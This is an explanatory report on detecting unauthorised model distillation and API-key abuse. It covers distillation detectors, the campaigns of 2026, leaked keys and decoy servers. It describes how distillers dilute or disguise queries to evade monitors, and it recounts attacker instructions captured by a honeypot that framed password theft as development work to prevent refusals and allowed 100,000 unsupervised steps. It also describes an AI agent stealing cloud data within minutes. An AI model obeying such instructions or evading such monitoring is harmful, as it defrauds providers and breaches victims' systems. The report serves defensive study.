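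Liu and colleagues' own detector drops the idea of judging customers one at a time. It takes a batch of 1,500 queries, which may come from many accounts, and compares it with past innocent traffic. An encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector then calculates

difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

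If both batches cover the same mix of topics, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the new batch contains a cluster of unusual queries, the similarity between the batches falls and the result rises. The owner sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of legitimate queries with each other, without needing examples of attacks.

The researchers tested this method on 14 pairings of attack queries with innocent ones. It caught every batch made up only of attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.3% of innocent batches. It caught 93.7% of batches with 10% attack queries and 59.0% of those with 5%. In a smaller set of tests with 5% attack queries, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

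They also tested attackers who chose queries that resembled innocent traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of traffic, this reduced detection from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copied model's accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews from 76% to 67%. Contaminated reference data was a bigger problem for the detector. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly innocent history, it wrongly flagged 62.7% of innocent batches.

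The false alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in daily use. Liu and colleagues drew their innocent test batches from the same collections as the reference batches, so their test didn't capture changes in customers' interests over time. Khilar tried the same kind of test on later weeks of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. It raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although Khilar had set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.

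Khilar's most robust detector summarises the topics each account asks about and compares them with the previous month's traffic. It then checks whether several accounts have shifted in the same direction, regardless of how far each has shifted. A distiller can add ordinary prompts to make each account look less unusual, but the prompts used for copying still shift all the accounts towards the same topics.

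To test the detector, Khilar planted 50 harvesting accounts in 17 weeks of logs that had not been used to design it. The false alarm rate was about 1.9%. Khilar also trained a small student model on the answers from each campaign and measured how much it improved on a school maths test.

| Campaign | Detected | Student's gain from 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a public maths dataset | 100% | 10.4 points |
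| The same questions, diluted with ordinary prompts | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Real users' prompts, chosen for their maths content | 4% | 2.2 points |

In this experiment, the most effective campaign that escaped every detector raised the student model's score by 4.4 points, 42% of the gain from the undisguised campaign. That result comes from one very small student on one test. A different student, which already had some skill at maths and mainly needed to learn the answer format, gained 9.8 points from only 100 queries and did as well when the queries were diluted or natural-looking. A developer whose model is already fairly capable may therefore lose little by disguising its queries.

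The detection rates are also hard to apply to a large service. The planted accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts examined, but 50 such accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms under control. When a campaign grew slowly enough to become part of the past traffic used to set the thresholds, detection of the undisguised version fell from 98% to 32%.

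### A mathematical limit

Better software may not be able to overcome some of these failures. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved in *Covert Learning* that certain simple models can be copied without an observer being able to tell what the copier is doing. This holds even if the observer sees every question and answer, and it holds for any detection method that runs in a practical amount of time.

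The proof depends on a problem called learning parity with noise being hard to solve. A parity function adds up the digits at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the total is odd or even. With enough correct answers, anyone can work out which positions the function uses. If some answers are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient way to find them from random strings alone, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no such way exists.

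The copier disguises each real question, q, by adding a random-looking mask, m, and asks about the sum. Parity functions have the convenient property that

f(q + m) = f(q) + f(m).

The copier built the mask from a secret and random examples whose answers it already had, so it can subtract the mask's effect and recover the answer to q, apart from occasional errors. The observer doesn't know the secret and sees only strings that look random. Anyone who could reliably tell the disguised questions from random ones could use the same method to solve the parity problem. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no practical monitor can distinguish the disguised questions from random ones. A monitor that flags 1% of customers who send random questions would therefore flag only about 1% of covert copiers.

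Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. They also covered the case where an observer tampers with the answers. With high probability, the copier either detects the tampering and stops or still gets a good copy. This case matters because the American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive.

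The theorem does not show that anyone can copy a large language model undetected. The disguised questions look like random strings, which a chatbot's customers don't normally send. A distiller would need disguised questions that read like ordinary language, and the proof doesn't provide any. The proof also assumes that the observer sees only questions and answers, so it doesn't rule out defences based on bank cards, identity documents, network addresses or the timing of requests.

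### Customers who look like copiers

Khilar gives a simpler limit that applies directly to chat traffic. The maximum detection rate is the acceptable false alarm rate divided by how often innocent groups behave exactly like a campaign. Suppose such groups appear in 20% of weeks, and the owner will accept false alarms in no more than 1% of weeks. Because the behavior is identical, the detector must flag these groups as often as it flags a campaign. If it caught the campaign more than 5% of the time, the innocent groups alone would cause false alarms in more than 1% of weeks (5% of 20%).

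Traffic from evaluation firms closely resembles traffic from someone copying a model, because these firms send thousands of test questions on narrow subjects. When Khilar added innocent accounts working through a school maths test, one detector flagged them in 87% to 88% of weeks, about as often as it caught real distillation (86%). The detector that looks for a shared direction flagged the testers every time when they used ten accounts and 34% of the time when they used three.

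Some legitimate customers send requests in much the same way as copiers. Legitimate resellers put many people's traffic through a few accounts, so the metadata may change constantly. Companies with large fleets of AI agents may use their full allowance day and night. Timing can show that accounts share software but not what the software is for. In Khilar's timing tests, traffic from a company that spread its work over ten keys looked exactly like traffic from a copying campaign.

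A wrongful ban can interrupt a customer's business, and banning a reseller cuts off everyone who buys through it, but a banned customer can at least complain. Help Net Security reports that the American agencies also suggest moving suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. A customer wrongly moved may never find out why the answers are slightly worse, so the owner may never discover the mistake. The agencies want evaluators to know when a model changes, but an owner who has mistaken an evaluator for a distiller won't know to tell the evaluator. The evaluator could then publish scores for a deliberately weakened model.

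The evidence an owner needs before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If one wrongful ban does as much harm as leaving ten harvesting accounts open, the owner should ban an account only when the odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1. In the earlier example, two independent flags gave roughly even odds and three gave 97 to 1, so the owner would need all three before banning an account. An identity check harms an honest customer much less than a ban does, so the owner could reasonably ask for one after a single flag.

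## How quickly were the copying campaigns of 2026 detected?

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused seven Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Only two cases have dates precise enough to show the longest that detection could have taken. OpenAI shut down one campaign 27 days after the first trace of it, and Anthropic knew of another within 49 days of the earliest copying it counted. Detection may have been much faster, because the companies have published when the copying happened but not when their staff first noticed it.

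### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic made its first accusations on 23 February, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Around the same time, Google complained of a single campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Most of the later cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 10 September report on seven developers, including the original three.

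For the campaigns against Claude, the start and end dates in this table mark the period in which Anthropic counted exchanges. The copying may have begun earlier or gone on longer.

| Campaign | Start | First detected | End | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, first cases | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but before MiniMax released its model | Undisclosed | 23 February |
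| Xiaomi | March | Undisclosed | April | 10 September |
| Alibaba, first count | 22 April | By 10 June | 5 June | About 25 June |
| Alibaba, second count | May | See first count | July | 10 September |
| Moonshot, second case | May | Undisclosed | July | 10 September |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | June | Undisclosed | July | 10 September |
| DeepSeek, second case | July | Undisclosed | July | 10 September |
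| SenseTime; MiniMax, second case | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 10 September |
| Campaign against OpenAI, partly linked to Moonshot | 1 July | Undisclosed, but by 28 July | 28 July | 30 September |

The companies have described some of the signs that gave each campaign away, but not which sign came first.

| Campaign | Volume | Signs described | Basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
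| DeepSeek, first case | Over 150,000 exchanges | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods | Request details that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot, first case | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of several types | Request details that matched senior staff |
| MiniMax, first case | Over 13 million | Undisclosed | Request details, infrastructure, product roadmap |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Xiaomi's own customers' conversations, replayed to Claude | Undisclosed |
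| Alibaba | 28.8 million, then over 151 million | One fixed prompt added to each request | Undisclosed |
| Moonshot, second case | Over 23 million | Customers' requests relayed to Claude | Undisclosed |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Claude's reasoning sent back to it for cleaning | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek, second case | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Customers' requests relayed to Claude | Undisclosed |
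| SenseTime | Undisclosed | Use of Claude to build distillation software | Undisclosed |
| MiniMax, second case | Undisclosed | A reseller that offers only American models | Reseller's ownership by a MiniMax shell company |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 requests in two days | Requests that shared an extraction pattern | Undisclosed |

In February Anthropic explained roughly how it had identified each developer, and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. In September it said it was highly confident in its attributions but gave much less of the evidence for them.

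### Catching a copy before it is finished

An owner most needs to learn of copying in time to limit the damage. By that measure, the MiniMax case of February is the best on record, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic says that early detection let it follow the campaign from data collection to the model's launch, which suggests that it did not cut MiniMax off immediately. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

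Owners have reasons to wait before banning accounts. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, rather than banning them one at a time, because resellers soon replace a banned account. An early ban could also warn the distiller to change its methods before the owner has found the remaining accounts. A campaign can therefore continue after it is detected, so the date it stopped gives only an upper limit on how long detection took.

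SenseTime left Anthropic much less to detect. According to Anthropic, apps and resellers logged their users' conversations with Claude, and SenseTime bought the transcripts from data suppliers. Nothing in those users' requests would have pointed to SenseTime, but the company also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Anthropic hasn't explained how it learned of the purchases, but it seems most likely to have found out through this direct use. A buyer that never used Claude directly probably wouldn't have appeared in Anthropic's logs.

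### OpenAI's 27 days

The campaign against OpenAI has the most complete timeline. The operators targeted the models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI encrypts before sending to customers, and had found a flaw that sometimes let them recover the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* places the earliest observed activity in the first week of July, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the date as 1 July. Volume stayed low until 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched the extraction pattern. OpenAI also found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It had fully disrupted the operation by 28 July.

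The disruption came 27 days after the first activity and four days after the first day of the spike. The shorter figure probably better reflects how well OpenAI's detection worked, because a detector that looks for groups has little evidence to work with while volume is low. The shared pattern linked thousands of users, but a limit on each user's requests would have stopped almost none of them, because even during the spike the average user sent only four of these requests in two days.

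Press accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the activity. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that OpenAI first spotted it on 1 July. If so, OpenAI detected it almost immediately, and the response took nearly four weeks. But OpenAI's phrase "earliest observed activity" could equally mean that staff noticed the spike later and used the logs to trace it back to that date.

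The reports also differ on how the count reached 15,000 users. Johnson writes that the number of suspicious users climbed to that level by 28 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI identified the larger cluster through further investigation, so many of those users may have been active all along. If so, an owner that judged the campaign's size from its first alarm would have missed most of the users.

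Most of the campaign's requests came too late to help Moonshot develop its Kimi K3 model, which was released on 16 July, eight days before the spike. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the campaign did help, but only the low-volume activity of early July could have contributed, and Moonshot would have had two weeks at most to use it. If the spike was meant to supply training data for a Moonshot model, it was for a later one.

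### Why Alibaba's total grew fivefold

Anthropic has given two very different totals for Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter of 10 June to two US senators, in which Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators linked to Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen. In its September report, Anthropic put the figure at over 151 million for May to July, but didn't mention the earlier total or break the new one down by month.

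The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. The extra exchanges could come from traffic after 5 June, or from earlier traffic that Anthropic had not yet connected to Alibaba when it wrote the letter.

Suppose first that the June count was complete. At most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges then fell in the overlap, and the rest came in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July. The daily average over those eight weeks would be at least

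(151 million − 28.8 million) ÷ 56 ≈ 2.2 million,

compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so traffic at this level is possible, though Alibaba would have had to stay fairly close to its peak for two months.

Now suppose that Anthropic had missed as much as possible in June. The overlap lasted 36 days, so even at 3 million exchanges a day it could include only 108 million. At least 43 million must therefore have come in the weeks after 5 June. Later traffic certainly explains part of the growth and could explain all of it. Later attribution may have added anywhere from zero to about 79 million exchanges.

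In the June figures, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each. At the peak described in September, roughly 3,500 accounts averaged about 850 a day each. This suggests that Alibaba either started a much more intensive operation after 5 June or was already running one that Anthropic had not tied to it.

Under either explanation, detection seems to have done little to stop the copying. If the growth came from later traffic, Alibaba took more than 120 million exchanges after Anthropic had identified it and told the US Senate. If much of the growth came from attributing earlier traffic to Alibaba later, Anthropic's June investigation had missed most of the campaign. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

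The 49-day limit on detection comes from the same letter. Anthropic must have known about the campaign by 10 June, 49 days after 22 April, and it may have known much sooner. The public learned of it about two weeks after the senators did.

### Bans within two hours

By October Anthropic was reporting much faster responses. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's announcement on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the bans often came within two hours of the start of a campaign. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, a French report on the same announcement, says "sometimes" rather than "often",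 so two hours could be a typical response time or one of the fastest.

Bans this fast are possible because a classifier automatically checks requests as they arrive. Its false positive rate is below 0.1%, but innocent customers may still have to pay for requests it blocks by mistake. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive.

Two hours is also long enough to collect a useful amount of data. Alibaba's operators would have made about 53,000 exchanges in that time at the average rate in Anthropic's June letter, and about 250,000 at the peak rate. Khilar's small student model improved noticeably after 3,000. A new campaign would probably start more slowly than Alibaba's at its height, but a distiller that can keep opening new accounts could collect its data in many short bursts. If each burst counts as a new campaign, the two hours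 measure how long a set of accounts lasts, and the distiller may continue for months.

The fall of 90% to 99% refers to reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that make up the models' written reasoning. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have learned to avoid its classifiers, the total omits what they extracted and the fall looks larger than it was. The figure also excludes ordinary answers, which are less valuable to distillers than the reasoning but still useful for training. Clubic adds that the results rest on internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold against new techniques.

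### Less copying, or copying elsewhere?

Data extraction can fall steeply at one company but much less overall. Suppose distillers take 100 units of data a month from Claude and 20 from OpenAI's models. Anthropic tightens its defences, and they now take five from Claude and 80 from OpenAI. Anthropic would correctly report a fall of 95%, but the total would have fallen only 29%, from 120 to 85. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* likewise objects that the October figures measure extraction on Anthropic's own platform, so they can't show whether the attackers gave up or went to other providers.

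At least one copier, Zhipu, switched to other models. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's safeguards made the attempt less effective. Anthropic then observed Zhipu's employees switching to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. They used the older Claude model mainly to grade the other company's answers.

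Press reports suggest that larger developers followed. In late October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. These were DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sources cited in the reporting said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser, according to IBTimes UK. The sources are anonymous, and none of the three companies had confirmed the story when these reports appeared.

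Even if the story is true, Anthropic's defences may not be the only reason for the move. Distillers want the best available teacher, and MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, though no ban had forced it to. Moonshot may also have been using both companies' models for some time. OpenAI linked Moonshot to the July campaign, and Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude covers the same month, well before the October announcement.

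The safeguards probably reduced the extraction of reasoning from Claude and moved some of the copying to other models. How much moved is unknown, and measuring it would require the main American developers to count suspected extraction in the same way over the same months and add up the results, including transcripts bought from resellers. In July alone, traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu overlapped with the campaign OpenAI was fighting, so one company's figures are a poor guide to the total.

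### What outsiders contributed

Outsiders mostly confirmed or widened cases that the model's owner had already opened. The partners that Anthropic mentioned in February had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic name the developers. In July, OpenAI worked with other providers to disrupt accounts that reached its models through those providers' services. OpenAI could not easily have closed those accounts alone.

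The largest developers also share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Claw Times, relaying a Bloomberg report of 6 April, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to exchange information about distillation, and that OpenAI had confirmed its part. If one company shares an indicator such as a suspicious network address in time, the next could detect a campaign within hours instead of weeks. One obstacle, The Slop News reports, is that the companies are unsure how much antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other.

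OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to the forum and to government channels, but the published accounts don't include the date. If other developers heard only when the public did, on 30 September, they heard 64 days after the campaign ended.

Independent researchers helped by finding the weakness rather than the people using it. In tests in early July, they recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. According to Johnson, OpenAI received the report in August, after the campaign had ended, so it probably played no part in the detection. It did show other model owners that they had a similar problem.

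Information seems to have flowed mainly from the companies to government officials. TechInformed reports that on 12 February, in a memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Anthropic sent its June letter to White House officials as well as senators, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. ASIS International describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the presidential science adviser, accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models.

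unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) lists the six companies named in the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Five of them also appear in Anthropic's report. The sixth, StepFun, does not, so the agencies must have had evidence from another company or from their own intelligence work. They also date the copying to late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first accusations. If they are right, the earliest campaigns may have gone undetected for far longer than the 27 and 49 days, although OpenAI had been raising the problem publicly since early 2025.

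### The replies from China

China's government rejects the accusations. On 9 September, its Ministry of Commerce said the American agencies' claims lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the charges groundless and stigmatising, unwire.hk reports.

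The accused companies have said little. In July, Moonshot denied that it had produced Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI president Greg Brockman thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, nor did Zhipu immediately respond to the October ones.

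The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a fuller defence. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's industry research institute, who sees the June accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Tian also argues that the whole industry uses distillation to compress models. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

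Anthropic agrees that distillation is ordinary, and it distils its own models. It objects to distillation without permission and to the fake accounts, stolen cards and stolen keys that it says distillers used to get access. The fact that distillation is common doesn't answer either objection. A company that trains on a rival's outputs against the terms of service may still be breaking its contract, and someone who pays with a stolen card is committing fraud whatever they use the answers for.

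The factual denial is harder to assess because the companies haven't published their logs. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the alleged use of GPT-6 Astra. It also notes that the accusations mainly concern breaches of service agreements, which no court has ruled on. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for the link to Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons".

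Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports American export controls on advanced chips and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its evidence could still be accurate, and some of the details it gives would be risky to invent. For example, Moonshot's staff, and perhaps some of its customers, could contradict the claim that Moonshot answered its customers' questions with Claude. But an outsider can't tell from such details how many of the exchanges Anthropic attributed correctly.

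The exchange totals are better read as the amount of unauthorised use that Anthropic linked to each developer than as the size of the training sets. The 23 million exchanges in Moonshot's second case include customers' requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean data it had already collected. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

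Publishing the raw logs would expose private conversations. Anthropic says the relayed requests contained names, email addresses and working passwords. Distillers would also learn from detailed logs which mistakes had given them away. An independent auditor could check a sample in confidence, comparing the accounts Anthropic attributed to each developer with the evidence for the link and the dates when its staff first flagged the activity.

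## What do surprise bills, fraud reports and attacked companies reveal?

Anthropic and OpenAI found the copying campaigns of 2026 mostly in their own traffic. Stolen keys, scams and break-ins also harm people outside the AI company, and some of those people have evidence the company doesn't. Their reports help only if they reach the company that owns the model and include details that company can look up.

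### From a leaked key to a bill

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to charge. Anyone who copies the key can make requests on the customer's account. Developers often leak keys by publishing code that contains them. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, counted more than 1.2 million exposed keys and other secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026).

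AI coding tools are one cause of leaked passwords and keys. When a developer tells Anthropic's Claude Code to stop asking permission for a command, the tool saves the command in a settings file, along with any password or key it contains. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in copies of such files on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Keys for AI models were among the most common.

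A leaked key can still be used after it is deleted from the code, because GitHub keeps the earlier versions and the key works until someone revokes it. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026).

Thieves can find and use such secrets quickly. In November 2026 Microsoft described an attack by an AI agent built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security. The agent searched GitHub, found an application's leaked password and used it to sign in to a Microsoft cloud service. Five minutes after starting the search, it was copying data from the place where the victim stored its other keys. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, it corrected them in about 28 seconds.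 Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average.

The five minutes also began with the agent's search, and the password might have been public for an hour or for years by then. The case therefore doesn't show how long a newly leaked key stays safe, though it does show that a customer who replaces leaked keys by hand can easily be too late. In a GitGuardian test, an ARTEX agent began looking for secrets within 13 seconds of starting work on a simulated code collection, even when its instructions didn't mention them. It found eight of the nine secrets the testers had hidden.

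A thief normally checks that a key works before using or selling it. Pillar Security describes an operation that found exposed AI services, tested them and resold the access. The customer, the provider and the payment company each see a different part of this process.

| Stage | Customer | Model provider | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key leaks | Perhaps a warning from the code-sharing site | Nothing, unless it searches public code | Nothing |
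| The thief tests the key | A charge too small to notice | A valid request, perhaps from a new address | Nothing |
| The thief uses or resells it | Rising usage, if anyone checks | Rising usage, new addresses, unfamiliar prompts | Nothing |
| The bill arrives | A total far above normal | A complaint or an unpaid bill | A large charge from a familiar company |

The payment company has little reason to object, because a real customer is paying a real supplier with the usual card. It learns more when a thief opens a new account with a stolen card, because the cardholder sees a charge from an unfamiliar company and disputes it. The provider then learns that the account was fraudulent, though this may take weeks if the cardholder reads only the monthly statement.

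Losses can grow fast in the meantime. In February 2026 a developer at a small company in Mexico wrote on Reddit that a thief had used a stolen key for Google's Gemini to run up $82,314 in 48 hours. The company normally spent $180 a month. If the thief spent at a steady rate, the cost was about $1,700 an hour. An alert after one hour would have saved nearly all the money, but after a full day about $41,000 would already have been lost. The rate is plausible, since Sysdig, the security firm that coined the term LLMjacking, estimated in May 2024 that a thief could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

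Other thieves spend slowly enough to keep a key for weeks. Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one customer's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a French-speaking political activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them and mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic. The activist got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

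Anthropic doesn't say whether the customers in those two cases noticed their bills. A customer who checked only the monthly invoice might have had no chance to stop the abuse. If the abuse lasts three weeks and is equally likely to begin on any day of a 30-day billing month, there is a 30% chance that it begins in the first nine days and ends before the invoice arrives.

A provider can also discover stolen keys from what the thief does with them. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a complaint in a federal court in Virginia against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft said it had discovered in July that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI Service to produce forbidden content. It established only later that the keys were stolen. The group sold access to the service along with software for getting past its safeguards, and buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities,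 among other things.

Microsoft could not say exactly how the group had obtained all the keys, which may have leaked long before July. A more unusual signal came later, when suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another after a court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

### What a decoy server can show

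Some victims of stolen access never receive a bill from an AI company, because they run a downloadable model on their own server and pay for the machine and electricity themselves. If a business leaves such a server open to the internet, strangers can use the model, and the business may notice only that the model has become slow. The model's developer doesn't see the requests, because they never reach its servers.

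Researchers study this kind of abuse with honeypots, decoy servers that look poorly protected and record whatever visitors send. Symantec ran one that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the operators of one attack tool sent it their complete working instructions, expecting a live model to carry them out.

According to Help Net Security, the instructions described around 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, breaking into web software and copying databases. They allowed the model to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They were also meant to prevent refusals, partly by presenting password collection as ordinary development work. A day later, a request from a different address contained a disguised script for installing cryptocurrency-mining software. The decoy recorded the script but did not run it.

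Symantec captured the instructions that the attackers gave the model. These are more useful to a model provider than most victims' logs, which show only the commands that reached their machines. A provider could search its own traffic for the same text and find the customers whose keys the attackers were using.

The number of requests the decoy received is less informative. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from visitors checking what the server offered, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files. One attacker can use many addresses, and one program can send thousands of requests, so neither number is a count of attackers. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy, which handled more than 113,000 requests in a month. Only 23% were aimed at AI models and agents.

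*Proof Over Prediction*, by the security company Zenity, gives a much smaller total of nearly 10,000 for a worldwide network of decoys. That total counts attempted attacks rather than requests, so it doesn't mean Zenity's decoys were in less danger. Zenity also found attackers using hijacked AI servers to run hacking agents against real organisations without the server owners' knowledge. This supports Symantec's concern, since Symantec's decoy could show what its visitors planned but not whether a real model would have done it.

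Decoys are a good way to measure how soon attackers find an exposed server. Within three hours, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found the decoy that Kaspersky describes. Requests probing the decoy's AI abilities began about an hour later.

Decoys don't show how long a real owner would take to notice an intruder. The people who run a decoy watch it from the start and can treat every visitor as suspicious because it has no genuine users, whereas a real business has to pick out the intruder from its own staff and customers. Decoys also can't show how many real servers attackers have taken over or how much the owners lose. They miss thieves who buy working keys from a broker and so don't need to scan for open servers, as well as attackers cautious enough to recognise a decoy and leave.

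### How investigations of misuse begin

Most scammers and hackers who pay for their own accounts don't cause a surprise bill, so the provider has to detect the misuse itself or hear about it from someone else. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributes. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic credits automated safeguards and investigations together, but doesn't say what prompted the investigations.

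Individual cases are slightly more informative. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes 37 cases of misuse other than distillation and explains how 14 of them began.

| Type of misuse | Outside tip | Anthropic's own detection or investigation | Not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Influence operations | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Conventional weapons | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
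| Biology | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Scams | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 12 | 23 | 37 |

Both tips concerned influence operations. One came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, and its partner INPACT. It led Anthropic to an account used to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The other came from OpenAI, which had seen a banned user return to its platform. Anthropic then looked for similar activity in Kenya and found an account used to produce political posts in batches of 50, written to look like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions.

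Outsiders could have prompted anywhere from 2 of the 37 cases (5%), if Anthropic found all 23 unexplained cases itself, to 25 (68%), if all 23 began with tips. The six hacking cases are all unexplained, although an attacked company would be most likely to complain about hacking.

Outsiders may have helped uncover even some of the 12 cases in the middle column. In three of them, Anthropic credits its detection systems or a classifier. In the other nine, it says only that it found the activity through its investigations, and an outside event could have prompted any of those investigations. One of the nine involved about 70 fake news websites run by a French advertising agency. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination in publicly available articles that the sites published within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025.

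That case also gives rare evidence of the delay between noticing misuse and acting on it. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If its staff spotted the articles on the day they appeared, they took at least 11 weeks to shut the operation down. But they may have found the articles later and worked backwards.

Partners can start an investigation when they have evidence that the provider can match to its own records. In February 2024, Microsoft (2024) described watching computers that it knew attackers were using and passing its findings to OpenAI. Microsoft knew which network addresses belonged to the attackers, and OpenAI could check which accounts had connected from them. Police can supply the same kind of link if they find an account name or key on a suspect's seized computer.

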